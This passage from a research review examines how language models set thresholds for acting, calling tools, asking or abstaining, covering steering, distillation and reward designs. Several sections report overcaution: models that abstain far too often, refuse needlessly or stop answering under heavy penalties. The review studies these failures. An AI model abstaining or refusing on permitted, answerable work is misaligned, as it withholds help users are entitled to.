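But the prompt for the film ratings stated an accuracy in the same way as the others, and the cost ratios were the same as in training, so the score mostly tests reading and arithmetic. It shows that a model can learn to follow the rule reliably when given both inputs. Code could do the same arithmetic without any training, but the model can also find the numbers in a paragraph of text.

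Without the stated accuracy, the model was right in about 84% of cases. It followed the trained template but invented an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly.

Even the 84% is weak evidence of self-knowledge. At a ratio of 2, the threshold for acting alone is 50%, so any accuracy in that range favours acting. At 8 or more, the threshold is at least 87.5%, so it favours escalating. At these ratios, the decision depends on the ratio rather than the case, and it is often right because most real accuracies lie on the same side of the threshold as the invented ones. At a ratio of 4, the 75% threshold is close to the invented figures, and the model was right only 48–68% of the time. A user would find this hard to notice because the response still contains a neat calculation.

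### When a cost is missing

A model that has learned to calculate also needs to recognise when it lacks the information to do so. In the version of the benchmark that withholds costs, one prompt about the failing student gives the cost of a missed dropout but replaces the cost of unneeded support with the intervention's length, about 45 minutes. The model should name the missing cost instead of deciding. Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned models on this task in both styles.

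| System | Correctly identifies which costs are missing, if any | Wrong action when both costs are present | Whole response right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-answer training | 85–99.7% | 12–27% | 78–94% |
| Training with reasoning | 59–93% | 9–50% | Lower than with short answers, for every model |
| Two models in sequence | 85–99.7% | 2–18% | 88–99% for five of the six |

Short answers were better for noticing a missing cost, but a model that had to both check for missing costs and decide became worse at deciding. The researchers therefore combined two fine-tuned copies of each model. The first, trained with short answers, checks whether both costs are present. If one is missing, it reports the probability and names the missing cost. Otherwise, it forwards the case to the second copy, which was trained with reasoning on complete cases only. This combination worked best for every model except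 Gemma E2B, where it came within two percentage points of short-answer training.

The first copy's reply would be useful to a person because it names the figure they need to supply. It suits a form or workflow that normally includes how bad each error would be. In ordinary conversation almost nobody gives this information for either error, so a model that required it for both would return nearly every case undecided, including cases where one action is plainly better.

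### Moving the threshold alone

In the FLIPACT study, Dong and colleagues tried to change only how readily a model recommends using a tool. They trained a probe to predict, from the model's activations, whether the model would answer yes or no to a FLIPACT question, regardless of which answer was correct. The probe therefore captures what distinguishes the model's yeses from its noes. It yields a steering vector that, when added to the model's activations, pushes the model towards acting.

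On When2Call, steering moved the criterion towards calling the tool in all five models of the main test. Mistral Small 24B's call rate rose from 37% to 55%, and its criterion (c) fell from +0.39 to −0.13. Gemma-2-9b's call rate rose from 24% to 29%. Accuracy changed by less than four percentage points in every model because steering mostly replaced misses with false alarms.

The method doesn't work reliably on every model. Of 16 models, 11 moved significantly towards acting, but only four of those also passed all the checks. One check required the method to move the model at least three times as far as random directions of the same size did.

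Steering has to run every time the model answers. To make the change permanent, the researchers trained an unsteered copy of each model to reproduce the steered model's answer probabilities (distillation). They trained these copies on half of the FLIPACT questions and tested on the other half. For comparison, they also trained copies of the original models on the correct answers. In the table, a positive τ means the model is too reluctant to recommend the tool, and a higher slope (a) means better discrimination.

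| Model | Training | Criterion for using the tool (τ) | Discrimination (a) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | +2.33 | 0.47 | 60% |
| | Distillation from the steered copy | −2.11 | 0.55 | 64% |
| | Correct answers | −0.02 | 1.09 | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | +1.88 | 0.75 | 65% |
| | Distillation from the steered copy | +0.86 | 0.73 | 70% |
| | Correct answers | +0.18 | 1.22 | 83% |
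| Gemma-3-12b | None | +2.17 | 0.36 | 59% |
| | Distillation from the steered copy | +0.30 | 0.35 | 61% |
| | Correct answers | −0.41 | 1.56 | 83% |
| Mistral Small 24B | None | +3.47 | 0.59 | 59% |
| | Distillation from the steered copy | +0.19 | 0.42 | 62% |
| | Correct answers | +0.08 | 1.16 | 79% |

Distillation moved the criterion a long way with no statistically significant change in discrimination. The data rule out a change of more than 0.12 in the slope for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma, but not for Qwen3-8B or Mistral, and Mistral's drop from 0.59 to 0.42 could be real. Qwen3-8B went from far too reluctant to act to far too ready, because the researchers chose the steering strength that moved the criterion furthest without disturbing discrimination, rather than the one that brought it to zero.

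Much of the change from fine-tuning was a stronger preference for the word "yes". When the researchers reversed the questions so that "no" meant using the tool, most of the effect reversed too. Qwen3-8B recommended the tool 30 percentage points more often with the normal wording but 11 points less often with the reversed wording.

#### The effect on other tests

The researchers then tested the distilled models on six benchmarks unrelated to FLIPACT. The criterion moved towards acting in all 23 model-benchmark combinations they could score. AUROCs, available for five of the benchmarks, changed by no more than about 0.012. This is stronger evidence that discrimination was preserved on those five than the FLIPACT slopes alone could provide.

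The shift was large on benchmarks with yes-or-no answers and small elsewhere. On QuestBench, the criterion c fell by 0.55 to 1.97, while on When2Call, which offers lettered replies, it fell by only 0.04 to 0.07. To test whether a preference for "yes" also explained the small shift, the researchers trained two models to imitate copies that simply favoured "yes". On the two benchmarks without yes-or-no answers, this training barely moved Gemma's criterion, but it moved Qwen3-8B's by half to three quarters as much as the original distillation had. So some general readiness to act does transfer, but only a little.

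Fine-tuning raised balanced accuracy in all ten combinations where the model had acted too rarely, by one to six percentage points. In the other 13 combinations, accuracy fell 12 times, usually by four points or less. It fell by nearly ten points for Mistral on When2Tool, where the model already caught almost every warranted case and could add little except false alarms.

A developer therefore has to know which way a model errs on the task at hand before moving its threshold. In a test of five models on five benchmarks, steering the models towards acting lowered accuracy in 12 of the 25 combinations. When the researchers instead used 50 labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength of steering, accuracy fell in only one combination and rose in five.

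Adding a constant, chosen from the same 50 examples, to the model's answer score worked about as well wherever there was a score to adjust. It improved five of 20 combinations and made none worse. Where a developer can read the scores, this is a simpler way to move the threshold than steering or fine-tuning. Steering has an advantage with free-text replies, which have no single score to adjust. With either method, a developer who considers some errors worse than others would weight the errors by severity and choose the setting with the lowest weighted total on the labelled examples, instead of the highest accuracy.

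### Training discrimination

Training on correct answers improved FLIPACT accuracy much more than moving the criterion did, by 17 to 24 percentage points. It also brought the criterion close to zero, roughly doubled the slope for three of the models, and more than quadrupled it for Gemma. But the gain in discrimination did not carry over to the outside benchmarks, where d' rose for some models and fell for others, and training on shuffled labels produced changes just as large. Knowing more precisely what a dehumidifier does to a room, for example, does little to help a model decide whether a user's request needs a flight-status lookup.

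Training on labels from a task can improve discrimination on that task. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-14B to answer trivia questions from TriviaQA. They left that model unchanged and trained a second copy on 8,000 labelled answers to predict whether each answer was correct. A separate rule showed an answer only if its calibrated probability of being correct was above a threshold of 65% or 85%.

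The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.779, when the original model judged its own answers, to 0.852. Averaged over the two thresholds, the system answered 30.9% of the questions instead of 20.2%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Changing the threshold alone would not normally do both, since answering more questions usually means accepting more doubtful answers. Rescaling the original scores with the same 8,000 labels gained nothing, so the improvement came from better discrimination and not from calibration.

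The AUROC also rose on a second set of questions, NQ-Open, from 0.648 to 0.787. But the system still scored slightly below one that never answered, because Terven and colleagues had fitted its calibration on TriviaQA and did not refit it for NQ-Open.

### Rewarding good choices

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each result, so nobody has to write out the right action for each case as in supervised training. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on what they call the knowing-doing gap, where a model works out what to do and then does something else.

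In one experiment, Gemma 2 27B chose among buttons that gave different random rewards and was told to follow a standard algorithm called UCB. The algorithm scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks the more often the button has been pressed, then presses the button with the highest score. An untried button has an infinite score, so the algorithm tries every button at least once.

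The model's reasoning identified the best button 87% of the time. But when the reasoning was correct, the model pressed that button in only 21% of cases. In 58%, it made the greedy choice, pressing the highest-scoring button it had already tried. In one response, it calculated values of 1.17 for the blue button, 1.47 for the green one and infinity for the rest, and gave the untried buttons priority in its reasoning, but then pressed the green one.

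A press is counted as greedy rather than correct only if the best button was one the model had never tried. The 58% therefore measures a reluctance to try something new, and recognising that an untried button has an infinite score is easy. The result is still a clear example of a model calculating correctly but not acting on the calculation, and uncertainty about probabilities can't explain the error.

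The researchers then trained the 2B and 9B versions with rewards from the buttons. After training, both lost less reward relative to always pressing the best button, and the share of the ten buttons that the 2B version tried rose by about 12 percentage points. Adding an extra point for each untried button raised the share tried to 70%, from 50% after ordinary training. Schmied and colleagues say that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they measured that gap only in the 27B model, which they didn't train this way. Their results therefore don't show whether training made the smaller models' actions follow their reasoning more often.

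Other remedies worked at least as well on this task. Supervised training on examples of UCB brought the 2B model close to UCB's performance. The 27B model nearly matched UCB without fine-tuning when it was made to press every button once at the start.

### Penalties that fix one threshold

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 apply reinforcement learning directly to the choice between answering and abstaining. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model on answerable and unanswerable questions and varied the penalty for abstaining on the answerable ones. With no penalty, the model abstained far too often, and its accuracy on answerable questions dropped sharply. A penalty of 1 reduced needless refusals more than a penalty of 0.5, and the model was still good at declining unanswerable questions. Changing the reward can therefore shift the threshold for answering, but each penalty needed its own training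 run.

Some projects make the reward for abstaining depend on how hard the question is. *TIAR* (2026) starts from a common scheme that gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so the threshold for answering is 50%. *TIAR* replaces the 0 with 1 − 2p, which ranges from 1 when every attempt at a question fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds.

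This strengthens the incentive without moving the threshold. At p = 25%, answering earns −0.5, while abstaining now earns +0.5 instead of 0. But the rewards for answering (2p − 1) and abstaining (1 − 2p) are still equal at p = 50%. *To Answer or to Abstain* gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and bases its reward for refusing on one minus the model's estimated chance of being right. Before the method's further adjustments, that also gives a threshold of 50%. Such rewards may help a model learn which questions it can answer, but they don't include a chosen amount by which an error is worse than abstaining.

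A heavy penalty for errors can also make a model answer too rarely. According to *Abstention as an Action* (2026), a model that starts out answering nearly everything and loses points on average may drift towards answering nothing instead of settling at the right threshold. The size of each correction depends on q(1 − q), where q is the chance that the model answers. This is 0.25 when q is 50% but about 0.01 when q is 1%, so a model that has almost stopped answering gets very little signal to start again. Training usually includes a term that keeps the new model close to the original, but its effect shrinks for the same reason.

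### One model for many cost ratios

A more useful model would follow whatever ratio of penalty to reward the prompt gives. He, He and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. The prompt states a target p, such as 90%, and the model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds p. The rewards follow the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues described for tests. Abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 1 point at a target of 50% and 9 points at 90%.

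An earlier attempt with the same rewards had produced models that ignored the target. He and colleagues trace this to a routine step in the training method. The method samples several responses to a question, subtracts the average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose half the responses are wrong answers and half are abstentions. At a target of 50%, the rewards are −1 and 0, which lie 0.5 on either side of their average. At 90%, they are −9 and 0, which lie 4.5 on either side. Dividing by the standard deviation turns both pairs into −1 and +1, so the target has no effect on training. Most groups of responses contained only one or two different rewards, so this was usually the case.

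To keep the large penalties at high targets from destabilising training, the researchers removed the division by gradually shrinking all the rewards for a given target p by the same factor, ending with 1 − p for a right answer and −p for a wrong one. This doesn't change the threshold, because the gain and loss keep the same ratio. At a target of 90%, a gain of 0.1 and a loss of 0.9 still balance when the chance of being right is 90%.

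Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased the resulting 4-billion-parameter model's abstentions from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The training reduced the model's ability only slightly. With the target at 0, where it had to answer every question, it was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 58.2% for a model trained in the ordinary way.

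But at a target of 90%, accuracy was only 81%, while a model that followed the rule perfectly would be right more than 90% of the time. The shortfall was largest on the obscure facts in SimpleQA-Verified, where accuracy averaged 38 percentage points below the target. A 30-billion-parameter model was hardly better, at 37 points below. There was no shortfall on primary-school mathematics. The models had learned to apply a stricter threshold when told to, but on obscure facts they still often failed to identify which answers were likely to be wrong.

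The researchers also compared this approach with the method of Damani and colleagues, which trains a model to report its confidence and leaves the threshold to an external rule. Scored by the penalties at each target, the external rule did better with the smaller model (0.235 against 0.214) and worse with the larger one (0.236 against 0.261). Training the threshold into the model therefore has no clear advantage in accuracy, but it allows finer control. The model trained to report confidence did so only in steps of 0.1, so cut-offs of 82% and 88% would have given identical results.

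Terven and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with penalties that varied with the prompt, and found no reliable benefit. Raising the threshold for answering from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions their model answered by only 2.0 percentage points. The share fell by 2.2 points for a control model trained with a reward that ignored the stated threshold.

Their rewards may explain this. They used 1 − p for a right answer and −p for a wrong one from the start, and He and colleagues found that models trained that way failed to distinguish targets. A right answer always earns exactly 1 more than a wrong one, so the model learns nothing about the threshold from a group of responses without abstentions. The training also used only 504 questions instead of 30,000.

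### Learning when to ask

Abstaining ends the task, but an agent can often ask a question and continue instead. *SpeakRL* (2025) bases an agent's reward on when it asks the user for clarification and on the quality of the question, as judged by another language model. The trained agents completed more tasks in shorter conversations. This result is encouraging for requests with a missing detail, where one question can prevent a lot of wasted work.

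It is less informative about the threshold for asking. Shorter conversations suggest that the agents didn't simply ask more, but how often they should ask depends on how the user's time compares with the harm of a wrong action. An agent should ask at a much lower chance of error when it is about to cancel a flight than when it is choosing a font. An agent trained with one fixed reward for asking would have to treat the two alike, unless its training also varied and stated the penalties, as the training with confidence targets did.
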